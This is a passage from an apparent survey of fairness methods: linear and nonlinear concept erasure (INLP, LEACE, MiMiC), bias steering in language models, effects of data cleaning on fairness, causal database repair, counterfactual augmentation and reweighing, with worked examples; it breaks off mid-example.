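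Ravfogel and colleagues first tried INLP on static GloVe vectors. A linear classifier separated strongly "male" from strongly "female" words perfectly before INLP, but was right only 49.3% of the time after 35 rounds. Removing ten learned directions reduced its accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked ones reduced it only to 80.7%, which means that much of the signal lies in directions people would not think to choose. INLP also passed two tests that hard debiasing had failed. The male and female words no longer formed separate clusters, and the three WEAT associations with names disappeared. But the correlation between a profession's original bias and the bias of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

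For the Bias in Bios dataset, the researchers edited each biography's vector and then retrained the occupation classifier. In each round of editing, they trained the gender classifier only on people from one randomly chosen occupation. Otherwise, gender might be unpredictable across the whole dataset but still predictable among nurses. They summarised the TPR gaps of the 28 occupations by their root mean square (RMS), which gives large gaps more weight than an ordinary average does. For example, gaps of 0 and 20 points have an RMS of about 14. With BERT, 300 rounds cut the RMS gap from 18.4 to 9.5 points, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

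Each round of INLP removes one dimension, so 300 rounds remove a large share of a 768-dimensional representation. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single projection along the difference between the groups' mean vectors removes gender from word embeddings about as well as INLP's many rounds, and changes the words' neighbours less.

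### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explained why the means are so important. They proved that three statements are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of gender has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, whatever convex loss function one uses.
- The women's vectors and the men's vectors have the same mean.
- Every coordinate of the vectors has zero covariance with the gender label.

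Part of the proof uses the fact that, with a convex loss, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction for a group equals its prediction for the group's mean vector. So if the groups share a mean, the predictor can do no better than give everyone its prediction for that mean.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the covariance zero while changing the vectors as little as possible, as measured by mean squared distance. Its formula is

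r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the vectors, W whitens them, P projects onto the whitened directions that covary with gender, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For two groups and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − s(x) d,  where s(x) = dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d

and *d* is the women's mean minus the men's. The score s(x) is a linear estimate of gender, so LEACE slides each vector along the line between the two means, and slides it further if its coordinates suggest one gender strongly.

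Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women and each vector has two coordinates, with means of (1, 0) for women and (−1, 0) for men. Each coordinate has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. An ordinary projection would set the first coordinate to zero, turning (3, 2) into (0, 2). LEACE gives (1, 2), because it replaces the first coordinate with its best linear estimate from the second, which is half the second coordinate. The second coordinate has the same average for both groups, so the estimate does too. The mean squared change is 1.5 for LEACE and 2 for the projection.

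Applying LEACE to BERT's vectors for Bias in Bios reduced linear gender prediction to chance. The occupation classifier's RMS gap fell from 19.8 to 8.4 points, and its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier to the edited vectors, its accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 15.8 points, reversing about two-thirds of the improvement.

### MiMiC

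Equal means still allow unequal decisions. If half the men score 0 and half score 2, while every woman scores 1, the averages match, but a cut-off of 1.5 selects half the men and no women. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, therefore matched the groups' covariances as well as their means. Their method, MiMiC (minimally modified counterfactuals), leaves the women's vectors alone and changes each man's vector to

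x′ = f + A(x − m),  where A = M^(−1/2) (M^(1/2) F M^(1/2))^(1/2) M^(−1/2)

Men have mean *m* and covariance matrix *M*, and women have mean *f* and covariance matrix *F*. With a single coordinate, *A* is the women's standard deviation divided by the men's. If men have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and women have 7 and 1, a man with a value of 14 moves to 7 + 0.5 × 4 = 9. He was two standard deviations above the men's mean and is now two above the women's. Matching only the means would have moved him to 11.

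MiMiC changes the vectors less than any other affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) that matches both quantities. If both groups have normal distributions, it is also the optimal transport map from one to the other. Singh and colleagues prove that, after the edit, the vectors for two people of the same gender are on average as far apart as those for two people of different genders. In their test, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender label, which is what chance would give.

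The methods were compared on the Bias in Bios dataset, with a new occupation classifier fitted after each edit. Each table cell gives the root-mean-square gap in true positive rate between genders, in percentage points, followed by the classifier's accuracy.

| Model | No edit | LEACE | Means matched | MiMiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 15.5; 79.9% | 13.7; 79.7% | 14.1; 79.7% | 9.3; 78.5% |
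| GPT-2 | 16.8; 67.6% | 9.3; 67.0% | 9.4; 67.0% | 7.0; 66.0% |
| Llama2-7b | 14.3; 78.6% | 13.3; 79.5% | 13.9; 79.7% | 8.5; 78.3% |

MiMiC cut the gap by about 40% in BERT and Llama 2 and by 58% in GPT-2, and lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.6 points. LEACE had little effect in BERT and Llama 2, as expected from the earlier refitting result.

A practical drawback of MiMiC is that applying it requires knowing which vectors belong to men. Singh and colleagues used a small neural network to predict gender from each vector with 96.8% accuracy, so the edit treats some people as the wrong gender. An employer may also be reluctant to run a gender classifier on every applicant. LEACE needs gender labels only when fitting the rule.

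### Between a dataset and a distribution

These methods combine the two approaches. Like hard debiasing, they edit vectors and leave the source of the texts unchanged. But LEACE and MiMiC use only the data's means and covariances, which are properties of a distribution that researchers estimate from a sample. MiMiC also has a rough target distribution, since it moves the men's vectors towards the women's mean and covariance. Sharma and colleagues compare both methods with a computed ideal distribution on the same biographies.

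Because the rules are formulas, a program can apply them to biographies written later. However, the guarantees hold exactly only for the sample used to fit the rules. They hold approximately for new texts from the same distribution and may fail for texts from another country or a different kind of website.

### What linear edits leave behind

Two groups can have the same mean and still be easy to tell apart. If men's values on some coordinate are −2 or 2 and women's are −1 or 1, a linear predictor learns nothing about gender from that coordinate, but a predictor that squares the value is always right. MiMiC would remove this difference in spread, but it can miss differences in the shape of the groups' distributions when their means and covariances are equal.

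Neural networks find such patterns easily. After INLP had reduced the accuracy of linear predictors on GloVe word vectors to 49.3%, a network with one hidden layer still predicted the words' gender leaning with 85.0% accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) tested LEACE on photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes and vectors from four image models. It measured AUROC, which is how often a predictor ranks a random person with an attribute above a random person without it. Guessing gives 0.5. On new photographs, average scores after erasure were 0.538 to 0.554 for linear predictors, but 0.863 to 0.903 for small neural networks.

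The leftover signal is a greater concern when a nonlinear system uses the vectors, such as a language model's own later layers. Linear edits can still change the model's behavior. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of several language models to remove information about parts of speech, rather than gender. LLaMA 7B's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, but stayed at 0.69 when they removed random directions instead.

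Several groups have also tried to erase nonlinear information. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) project the vectors onto fewer dimensions while aligning the groups' distributions. Keeping fewer dimensions makes gender steadily harder to recover, but it also leaves less room for other information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a function that erases a concept perfectly if the vectors can take only finitely many values and their distribution is known. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is intractable to prevent every nonlinear predictor from recovering a concept while preserving other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

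On Bias in Bios, Akbari and colleagues (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that earlier nonlinear methods left men and women distinguishable within each occupation. Their own method, Obliviator, directly minimises the statistical dependence between the vectors and gender. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, report a better balance than Obliviator between hiding gender and predicting occupation. They train an encoder, which turns a vector *x* into an edited vector *z*, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild *x* from *z* and the person's gender *c*. Training minimises

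average ‖x − decoder(z, c)‖² + λ HSIC(z, c)

HSIC measures dependence and, with suitable settings, is zero only when *z* and *c* are independent. If they are independent and the decoder rebuilds every vector perfectly, no predictor can recover gender from *z*, and *z* keeps all the other information.

Real training reaches neither ideal. The theorem also assumes that everything else in the text is independent of gender, which isn't true of Bias in Bios, where occupation is related to gender. In simulations, Simai and colleagues found that small departures from independence did correspondingly little harm.

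### When gender and occupation are correlated

Ravfogel and colleagues measured the effect of such a correlation by predicting the sentiment of tweets, half of them in African American English and half in Standard American English. They varied the share of happy tweets that were in African American English. At 50%, INLP reduced accuracy from 76% to 75% and the TPR gap from 19 to 16 points. At 80%, it reduced the gap from 45 to 15 points, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Dialect alone predicts sentiment correctly 80% of the time in that dataset, so some of the lost accuracy came from relying on dialect, which a fair classifier shouldn't do. But 67% is also well below the 75% at an even split, so INLP probably removed some real signs of sentiment.

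He and colleagues prove that a conflict of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a dataset contains only nurses and surgeons, and that 80% of the women are nurses but only 20% of the men. A "nurse score" averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, regardless of gender. The women's average is then 0.8 and the men's 0.2, so the vectors reveal gender simply by revealing occupation. LEACE has to make the averages equal. If it does so by shifting each gender's scores by a fixed amount, the result is:

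| | Nurses, before | Nurses, after | Surgeons, before | Surgeons, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Men | 1 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Both genders now average 0.5, but a female nurse looks less like a nurse than a male nurse does. Her value is also only 0.4 above a male surgeon's, down from 1. In general, when an attribute and a task are correlated, vectors with equal overall group means either carry no linear information about the task or have unequal group means within at least one task label. This is the vector version of the conflict between demographic parity and equal error rates.

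Removing an attribute can make a model much worse at its main task. He and colleagues used LEACE to hide whether a patient had a chest tube in 19,237 chest X-rays used to detect collapsed lungs. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. The AUROC of a linear detector fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated collapsed lungs became harder to detect than untreated ones. A predictor given the diagnosis could still detect tubes with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870.

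Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the means within each diagnosis instead of overall. With this method, the linear detector scored 0.865, and tubes were about as detectable as after LEACE, at 0.767. For the face photographs, TC-LEACE helped mainly when the two attributes were strongly correlated, and the improvement across all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

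*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) instead adds a condition to LEACE that preserves the vectors' covariance with the task label. But He and colleagues found that this barely changed the results on X-rays after they retrained the linear detector.

The TPR gap compares men and women within an occupation, so erasing gender within each occupation is closer to what equal opportunity requires. This may partly explain why INLP, which trained its gender classifiers within occupations, halved BERT's gap even after retraining, while LEACE did not.

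### Steering a model as it answers

Chatbots and image assistants produce answers instead of feeding a vector to a separate classifier. Researchers can *steer* them by changing their hidden vectors during each response, often by adding a fixed vector. Singh and colleagues justify this by noting that adding the difference between two groups' means is the smallest affine change to one group that makes the means equal.

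*FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses such a vector to reduce stereotyping by gender, age, race and other characteristics. The vector is computed from 110 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, but one has a stereotyped answer and the other a neutral one. One question says that a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old had a meeting, and asks who forgot about it. The neutral answer is that there isn't enough information. The vector is the average difference between the model's hidden states for the two versions, taken at a middle layer. A linear classifier checks each new prompt's hidden state, and FairSteer adds the vector only if the classifier detects bias.

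On BBQ, a set of 58,492 such questions, accuracy rose from 48.6% to 74.0% for Llama2-13B and from 71.0% to 90.2% for Llama3-8B. Adding the vector to every prompt reduced Llama3-8B's accuracy to 62.2%, so the method needs the classifier. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by at most 0.4 points in the six models.

However, Li and colleagues also used BBQ to train the classifier, compute the vector and choose the layer, so the BBQ results are weak evidence about other kinds of bias. On UNQOVER, a different set of questions, Llama3-8B improved from 20.8% to 58.0%. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a similar one, Llama3-8B's score fell only from 67.8 to 66.8. A score of 50 would mean no preference.

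Direct Steering Optimization (DSO) learns its edit from the model's answers instead of from differences between means. In *DSO*, Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (CVPR 2026) showed models pictures of a man and a woman with the same occupation and asked, for example, "Who is the doctor?" A fair model should choose the man and the woman equally often. For each occupation, they measured the absolute difference between the shares of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers, then averaged these differences across occupations.

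DSO changes a hidden vector *h* to

h′ = h + λ(a ⊙ h + b)

where ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates. Reinforcement learning chooses *a* and *b*. An answer loses a point if it goes in the direction the model already favours for that occupation, and gains a point otherwise. A limit on the KL divergence keeps the edited model's answers close to the original's. After training, the user can set λ anywhere from 0 (no edit) to 1. The table also gives accuracy on pictures in which only one person has the occupation.

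| Model | λ | Bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B VL | 0 | 25.8% | 96.5% |
| | 0.2 | 15.4% | 95.7% |
| | 1 | 8.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 | 26.5% | 95.4% |
| | 1 | 15.0% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0 | 30.2% | 94.8% |
| | 0.4 | 24.6% | 94.2% |
| | 1 | 23.4% | 88.0% |

At the strongest setting, the loss of accuracy ranged from zero in Gemma to 16.5 points in Qwen. In a text-only test of whom a pronoun refers to, DSO reduced the bias of Qwen2.5-3B from 60.4% to 5.9%, but the model answered "don't know" to 45.6% of questions that had a clear answer, up from 13.6%. Paes and colleagues trained and tested DSO only on occupations and two perceived genders, and they did not compare it with retraining the model.

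## Cleaning records and text

Engineers routinely clean data before training a model. They fill gaps in tables, replace suspicious values and filter out unwanted text, usually with automatic rules and usually to make the model more accurate. These edits can also change how fair the model is. Researchers have developed other edits to rows and words specifically to reduce bias.

### Automated cleaning of tables

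Guha, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, tested whether routine cleaning makes models fairer or less fair. They used Adult, a 2018 census dataset from California with the same income task, two credit datasets and a heart-disease dataset covering 70,000 patients. Depending on the dataset, they compared men with women, white people with everyone else, or older people with younger ones. They looked for three kinds of error:

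| Error | Detection | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing value | Empty cell | For numbers, the column's mean or most common value; for categories, the most common value or a constant that marks the gap |
| Outlier | More than three standard deviations from the mean, far outside the middle half of the values, or picked out by an algorithm that looks for unusual records | The column's mean or most common value |
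| Label error | Cleanlab, a program that uses a model's predictions to estimate which labels are wrong | The opposite label |

They trained 26,400 models of three types (logistic regression, nearest neighbours and boosted decision trees). Each comparison was between 100 models that used cleaned data and 100 that used the original. Their two fairness measures were the TPR gap and the difference between groups in *precision*, the share of people with a positive prediction whose true label is positive. A bank wants high precision because it loses money on bad loans, while customers who would repay want a high true positive rate.

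| Error cleaned | Less fair | No significant change | Fairer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 51 (24%) | 128 (59%) | 37 (17%) |
| Outliers | 74 (20%) | 273 (72%) | 31 (8%) |
| Label errors | 14 (33%) | 18 (43%) | 10 (24%) |

Most cleaning made no significant difference to fairness, but fairness worsened significantly in 139 comparisons and improved significantly in 78. Accuracy rose in 60 of those 139, so a team that monitored only accuracy would have seen an improvement. Fairness worsened more often than it improved because of the gap in true positive rate (TPR), which widened in 32.7% of comparisons and narrowed in 7.5%. The precision gap narrowed slightly more often than it widened. These percentages can't be used as the odds for a new dataset, because all the comparisons come from the same five datasets.

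Choosing the cleaning method carefully avoids most of the harm to fairness. Guha and colleagues grouped the comparisons into 40 cases, each covering one dataset and group, one error type and one fairness measure. At least one cleaning method did not reduce fairness in 38 of the cases, and at least one improved it in 20. Only six of those 20 cases concerned the TPR gap.

### How filling gaps can distort a group

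Guha and colleagues found that missing values were more common in the disadvantaged group in four of their six comparisons. To see why this matters, suppose a lender has records of 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group can repay a loan. Men who can repay earn $80,000 and the other men earn $40,000, while women who can repay earn $60,000 and the other women earn $20,000. An income cut-off of $55,000 therefore correctly separates everyone who can repay from everyone who can't.

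Now suppose that 10 men and 40 women left their income blank, and that people who can repay were as likely to leave it blank as people who can't. The lender fills every gap with the mean of the recorded incomes, $52,000.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Missing incomes | 10 | 40 |
| True mean income | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Mean income after filling | $59,200 | $44,800 |
| TPR with complete data | 100% | 100% |
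| TPR after filling | 90% | 60% |

The filled value overstates women's average income, because men supplied most of the recorded figures. It also gives the same income to people who can repay and people who can't. Everyone with a filled income falls below the cut-off, so the lender rejects 20 creditworthy women but only five creditworthy men. With a cut-off of $50,000, the lender would accept everyone with a filled income, including 20 women and five men who can't repay. Filling the women's gaps with their mean of $40,000 would correct the group's average, but the lender would still reject the 20 creditworthy women at either cut-off.

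A model can do better if its input shows which values were missing. This may explain why filling missing categorical values with a constant that marks them as missing improved fairness in 22 comparisons, against 15 for other ways of filling them. In the Californian data, for example, a missing occupation often means that the person is under 18, and filling it with the most common occupation would hide this.

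Researchers often delete incomplete rows instead of filling the gaps. Guha and colleagues did this to prepare their "uncleaned" training data, since most models cannot handle gaps, so their result for missing values mainly compares filling with deleting. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) describes earlier research with a similar result, in which filling gaps gave higher accuracy but lower fairness than deletion. It also cites evidence that the effect depends on why the values are missing and on the type of classifier. An employer can't delete a new applicant's record because a box is blank, however, so a model in use still needs some way to handle gaps.

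### Later studies of cleaning

Guha and colleagues (2024) published a longer journal version under the same title. While working on it, they found that the benchmark software they had built on sometimes recorded results under the wrong cleaning method. They fixed the bug and ran every experiment twice, with identical results. The 2023 study used the same software, so its counts may contain errors, and the 2024 figures are more reliable.

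The journal version adds demographic parity as a measure. It also compares groups defined by two attributes, such as white men and Black women. The table shows how often filling missing values significantly widened or narrowed each gap.

| Gap between groups | One attribute: wider | One attribute: narrower | Two attributes: wider | Two attributes: narrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 37.0% | 14.8% | 22.2% | 27.8% |
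| Precision | 22.2% | 30.6% | 5.6% | 51.9% |
| Positive rate | 36.1% | 24.1% | 38.9% | 22.2% |

So the same cleaning can look harmful or helpful depending on the measure and the groups. The case for outlier repair is weaker, because it lowered accuracy in nearly half of the comparisons. For groups defined by one attribute, it widened the TPR gap in 48.7% of comparisons and narrowed it in 3.7%. Guha and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to detectors that flag many valid records. Label repair usually raised accuracy and tended to narrow the TPR gap while widening the precision gap. However, they did not correct the test labels, so these results were measured against labels that may contain mistakes.

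By contrast, Sudlow, Naline and Bouchenak (2026), in *Automated Data Error Cleaning Impact on Federated Learning Utility and Fairness*, found that cleaning worsened fairness about as often as it improved it. They studied federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their records. Each organisation trains on its own data, and a server combines the results. They applied 21 cleaning methods to five datasets, including Adult, and used five fairness measures. Depending on the measure, fairness worsened in 41% to 52% of comparisons and improved in 42% to 53%. The TPR gap widened in 47% of comparisons and narrowed in 43%.

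At most 10% of these fairness results were insignificant, far fewer than in the earlier study. Part of the reason may be that the statistical test treats measurements from 20 successive rounds of the same training run as separate experiments, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The choice of repair again made a large difference. When the researchers used the middle half of the values to define outliers, replacing the outliers with the mean worsened fairness in 66% of comparisons, while deleting the records that contained them worsened it in 41%.

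Cleaning can also interfere with methods designed to reduce bias. Sudlow and colleagues tested a bias-mitigation method on the Adult dataset with logistic regression. The method alone left a difference of 0.3 points between racial groups' positive rates, but when they cleaned the data first, the difference was 3 to 4 points.

### Causal database repair

Ordinary cleaning tries to correct individual values. In *Interventional Fairness*, Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) instead present Capuchin, a system that inserts and deletes rows in a fixed table until the table's distribution has a chosen statistical property. They describe the repaired table as a sample from a hypothetical fair world.

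The user first divides the columns into admissible and inadmissible ones. An attribute is *admissible* if it is acceptable for a characteristic such as sex to influence the outcome through it. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44.3% of men who applied for graduate study but only 34.6% of women. Women tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates, and within departments there was a slight bias in favour of women. Someone who considers the choice of department admissible would conclude that the overall gap is not evidence of discrimination.

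Capuchin then enforces *conditional independence*. Among people with the same admissible attributes *A*, the outcome *Y* must not depend on sex *S* or on the inadmissible attributes *I*:

P(Y | S, I, A) = P(Y | A)

Salimi and colleagues prove that any classifier that closely learns the outcomes in such a table is fair in a causal sense. Changing applicants' sex while holding their admissible attributes fixed would not change the share the classifier accepts. Earlier causal methods required a full model of what causes what, but this proof does not.

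An imaginary college from their paper shows why the condition applies within departments:

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Department A | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Department B | 16 of 80 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Whole college | 32 of 100 (32%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

The college satisfies demographic parity, although each department strongly favours one sex. In department A, the odds of admission are 16 to 4 for men and 16 to 64 for women, so the men's odds are 16 times as high. If admission were conditionally independent of sex given department, the ratio would be 1.

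The simplest repair recalculates how common each combination of attributes should be:

P′(Y, S, I, A) = P(Y, A) × P(S, I, A) / P(A)

This keeps each department's applicants and its overall admission rate but makes the rate the same for both sexes. Department A admits 32 of its 100 applicants, so the repaired table has about 6 admitted men out of 20 and 26 admitted women out of 80. In effect, the program replaces ten admitted men with rejected ones and ten rejected women with admitted ones, much as relabelling would.

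Another version looks for the smallest number of insertions and deletions. Suppose a department's file contains an admitted woman, a rejected woman and an admitted man, but no rejected man. Every man in the file is then admitted, but not every woman. A single change, either inserting a rejected man or deleting the admitted one, would remove this pattern. In a real table, each change can create new violations elsewhere, and finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Capuchin therefore passes the problem to a general-purpose solver. The solver must enforce independence, and it keeps existing rows and avoids adding new ones as far as possible.

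In an experiment on the Adult dataset, Salimi and colleagues treated marital status as inadmissible, because the income column gives household income for married people and more of the men in the data are married. They treated occupation, education, age and working hours as admissible. A partial repair removed almost half of the measured discrimination and lowered accuracy by 1%. Repairing the table reduced bias by a similar amount to dropping sex and marital status, but gave much higher accuracy. The bias that remained after repair generally favoured women.

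The result depends heavily on which variables the user treats as admissible. In a second experiment, which used criminal records from Florida, the researchers treated prior convictions as admissible when predicting who would reoffend. If convictions partly reflect where police patrol, the repair leaves that bias in place by design.

Missing columns cause a different problem. Salimi and colleagues describe a second college that admits exactly the qualified applicants. In Department A, all ten men who apply are qualified and admitted, as are 40 of the 50 women. A repair that used only sex, department and outcome would even out these admission rates by recording some qualified men as rejected. If someone had recorded the applicants' qualifications, adding them as an admissible column would prevent this.

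### Deleting and swapping gendered words

The simplest way to hide gender in a text is *scrubbing*, or deleting words such as "she" and "Mr". In the experiment by Prost and colleagues on Bias in Bios, scrubbing left most of the TPR gap. It can also delete information that the task needs. *Controlling Bias Exposure for Fair Interpretable Predictions* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "He is a congressman and he is good at singing". Without "he" and "congressman", an occupation classifier might classify the man as a singer.

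*Counterfactual data augmentation* (CDA) keeps the gendered words but adds a copy of each text with the genders swapped. The copy of a female surgeon's biography uses "he", so "he" and "she" appear equally often for every occupation in the training data. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) swapped pronouns and the titles Mr, Ms and Mrs in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*. Even these few swaps depend on grammar, because "her" becomes "his" in "her patients" but "him" in "they thanked her".

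Chen and colleagues compared swapping with undersampling, which discards texts from the over-represented gender. They measured bias on the Bias in Bios dataset in two ways. The *statistical* gap is the usual difference in true positive rate between women's and men's biographies. The *causal* gap is the change in true positive rate when each biography is replaced with its swapped copy.

The two gaps can have opposite signs. A simple word-counting model recognised female pastors slightly more often than male ones, by 1.3 points, yet changing male words to female ones in the same biographies lowered the recognition rate by 8.8 points. The female pastors' biographies presumably contained other words that helped the model identify them as pastors.

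The table gives results for BERT, averaged over three training runs. Each gap is a root mean square over the 28 occupations.

| Training data | Statistical TPR gap | Causal TPR gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.5 points | 1.5 points | 95.6% |
| Undersampled | 5.3 points | 0.6 points | 95.0% |
| Swapped copies added | 6.5 points | 0.1 points | 95.7% |
| Both | 4.7 points | 0.1 points | 95.1% |

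Swapping almost eliminated the causal gap but barely changed the statistical one: the reduction of one point is about the size of the variation between training runs. Undersampling did more for the statistical gap and also reduced the causal gap, though less than swapping did. (The accuracies are higher than in other experiments on this dataset because Chen and colleagues kept each biography's first sentence and blanked out only the occupation.)

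Another test helps explain the difference. Chen and colleagues set the word-counting model's weights for all gendered words to zero, which has the same effect as scrubbing those words from its input. The causal gap became exactly zero, since the model now scored a biography and its swapped copy the same. Most occupations still had a statistical gap, because other words also differ between men's and women's biographies. Swapping leaves those words in place, but undersampling changes how often they occur with each occupation because it removes whole biographies.

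In toxicity detection on a dataset of online comments, each method widened the gap that the other was designed to reduce. Both gaps compare comments about women with comments about men. Undersampling reduced the statistical gap in positive rates from 2.8 to 1.5 points but raised the causal gap from 0.9 to 1.7. Swapping reduced the causal gap to 0.3 but raised the statistical gap slightly, to 3.0. Using both methods reduced the statistical gap to 1.9 and the causal gap to 0.1. A developer who tests a method only on the measure it was designed for will therefore overestimate its benefit.

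### Rewriting text to reach a distribution

Swapping follows a fixed list of words, whereas a language model can rewrite a whole sentence. He, Wang and colleagues note that a biased text is often hard to rewrite in neutral terms without changing its meaning. It therefore makes sense to rewrite as few texts as possible. Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025) calculate this minimum number in *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*.

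Their targets are misleading shortcuts, not demographic bias. In film reviews, for example, the word "not" is more common in negative reviews, so a model may learn to treat it as a sign of a bad review. Sun and colleagues want the *information gain* of such a feature to be zero:

IG(Y, B) = H(Y) − H(Y | B) = 0

*Y* is the correct answer, *B* is the feature, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The equation means that knowing whether "not" is present makes the answer no easier to guess. To achieve this, they require all the answers to be equally common among texts with the feature, and likewise among texts without it.

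Suppose a dataset has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and "not" appears in 20 of the positive ones and 60 of the negative ones. If the program adds "not" to *x* positive reviews and removes it from *y* negative ones, the counts match when 20 + x = 60 − y. The total x + y must therefore be 40, and one solution is to rewrite 20 of each:

| | With "not", before | With "not", after | Without "not", before | Without "not", after |
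|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 20 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Negative reviews | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

With more features and answers, the program finds the smallest number of texts to rewrite by linear programming, a standard technique for minimising a total under constraints. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then rewrites the chosen texts without changing their correct answers. It might replace "remembering" with "cannot forget". The program checks that each new text has the required feature and allows up to three attempts.

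Sun and colleagues trained Llama on the rewritten data and tested it on two sets of questions designed to defeat shortcuts. Accuracy rose from 69.4% to 72.3% on one and from 62.2% to 65.3% on the other, but fell by about half a point on ordinary questions of the same two types. Training on the data Llama had rewritten also helped a different model, Gemma 2 9B, which improved by 1.5 and 3.4 points on the two difficult sets.

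The method would need changes before it could reduce gender bias in the Bias in Bios dataset. Requiring equal numbers for every answer would mean having as many male rappers as male professors, although the dataset has far more professors than rappers. Zero information gain requires only that women make up the same share of every occupation. Rewriting that only turned "he" into "she" would have the same weakness as swapping.

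### Filtering web text

Developers train large language models on so much text that they usually delete unwanted pages instead of rewriting them. One widely used collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), excludes every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the list was first used to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes "porn" and "sex", a slur against gay men, and a word that some Black speakers use among themselves.

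A filter that matches single words ignores context, so it deletes sexual health advice along with pornography, and discussions of a slur along with its use as an insult. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) reports research showing that the C4 blocklist disproportionately removes text written by and about minorities. Filters based on an automatic toxicity score have a similar effect, and can also make the resulting model worse at predicting text.

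Such a filter changes the distribution even though nobody has chosen a target. If pages about a minority make up 2% of a collection, and the filter deletes 30% of them but only 5% of other pages, their share drops to about 1.5%. The model then learns less about the group and from its members, as it would if the collection had under-sampled them. Removing insults may still be worthwhile, but a developer has to examine the deleted pages to find out what else the filter removed.

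The survey also describes a software package that filters texts so that their distribution resembles that of a chosen dataset, such as a high-quality one. The choice of dataset then determines whose writing counts as good, and a narrow choice could exclude the same groups as a blocklist.

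## Reweighting and relabelling the records of a table

An engineer can adjust a table that records people's groups and outcomes so that a good outcome is equally common in each group. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe three ways to do this: changing some labels, giving records different weights, and resampling the data by duplicating or dropping records. Of the GitHub projects examined in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), 20.7% resampled their data, making it the most common way to correct bias before training.

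### How reweighing works

Suppose 60 men and 40 women applied for a job, and the employer hired 36 of the men (60%) and 12 of the women (30%). Kamiran and Calders call the difference of 30 percentage points the discrimination in the dataset. It is the demographic parity gap, measured on the recorded labels instead of a model's predictions.

*Reweighing* is their version of reweighting. It aims for a weighted table in which group and label are independent, while the share of women and the overall hiring rate stay the same. Independence means that each combination of group and label should have the probability P(group) × P(label). Its actual probability is P(group, label), so each record needs the weight

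w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

For hired women this gives 0.4 × 0.48 / 0.12 = 1.6.

| | Records | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 36 | 0.8 | 28.8 |
| Rejected men | 24 | 1.3 | 31.2 |
| Hired women | 12 | 1.6 | 19.2 |
| Rejected women | 28 | 0.74 | 20.8 |

The weighted counts still add up to 60 men and 40 women, but the hiring rate is now 48% for both. A training algorithm multiplies the error on each record by that record's weight, so a mistake about a hired woman counts twice as much as the same mistake about a hired man.

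### Why the model can remain unfair

Reweighing gives everyone with the same group and label the same weight, so it doesn't change P(features | group, label). For example, each feature remains as common among hired women as it was before. Equal hiring rates in the training labels therefore don't guarantee equal rates in a model's predictions.

In a model that uses each applicant's sex and estimates probabilities accurately, the weights multiply the odds of being hired by 0.8/1.3, or 0.62, for every man, and by 1.6/0.74, or 2.15, for every woman. With a threshold of 1/2, this is the same as leaving the data alone and requiring a probability of at least 62% for men and 32% for women. Reweighing therefore changes the decision only for men between 50% and 62% and women between 32% and 50%.

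There may be no such people. Suppose the only useful feature is whether an applicant has an unbroken employment record:

| | Hired, with unbroken record | Hired, without |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 30 of 36 (83%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Women | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |

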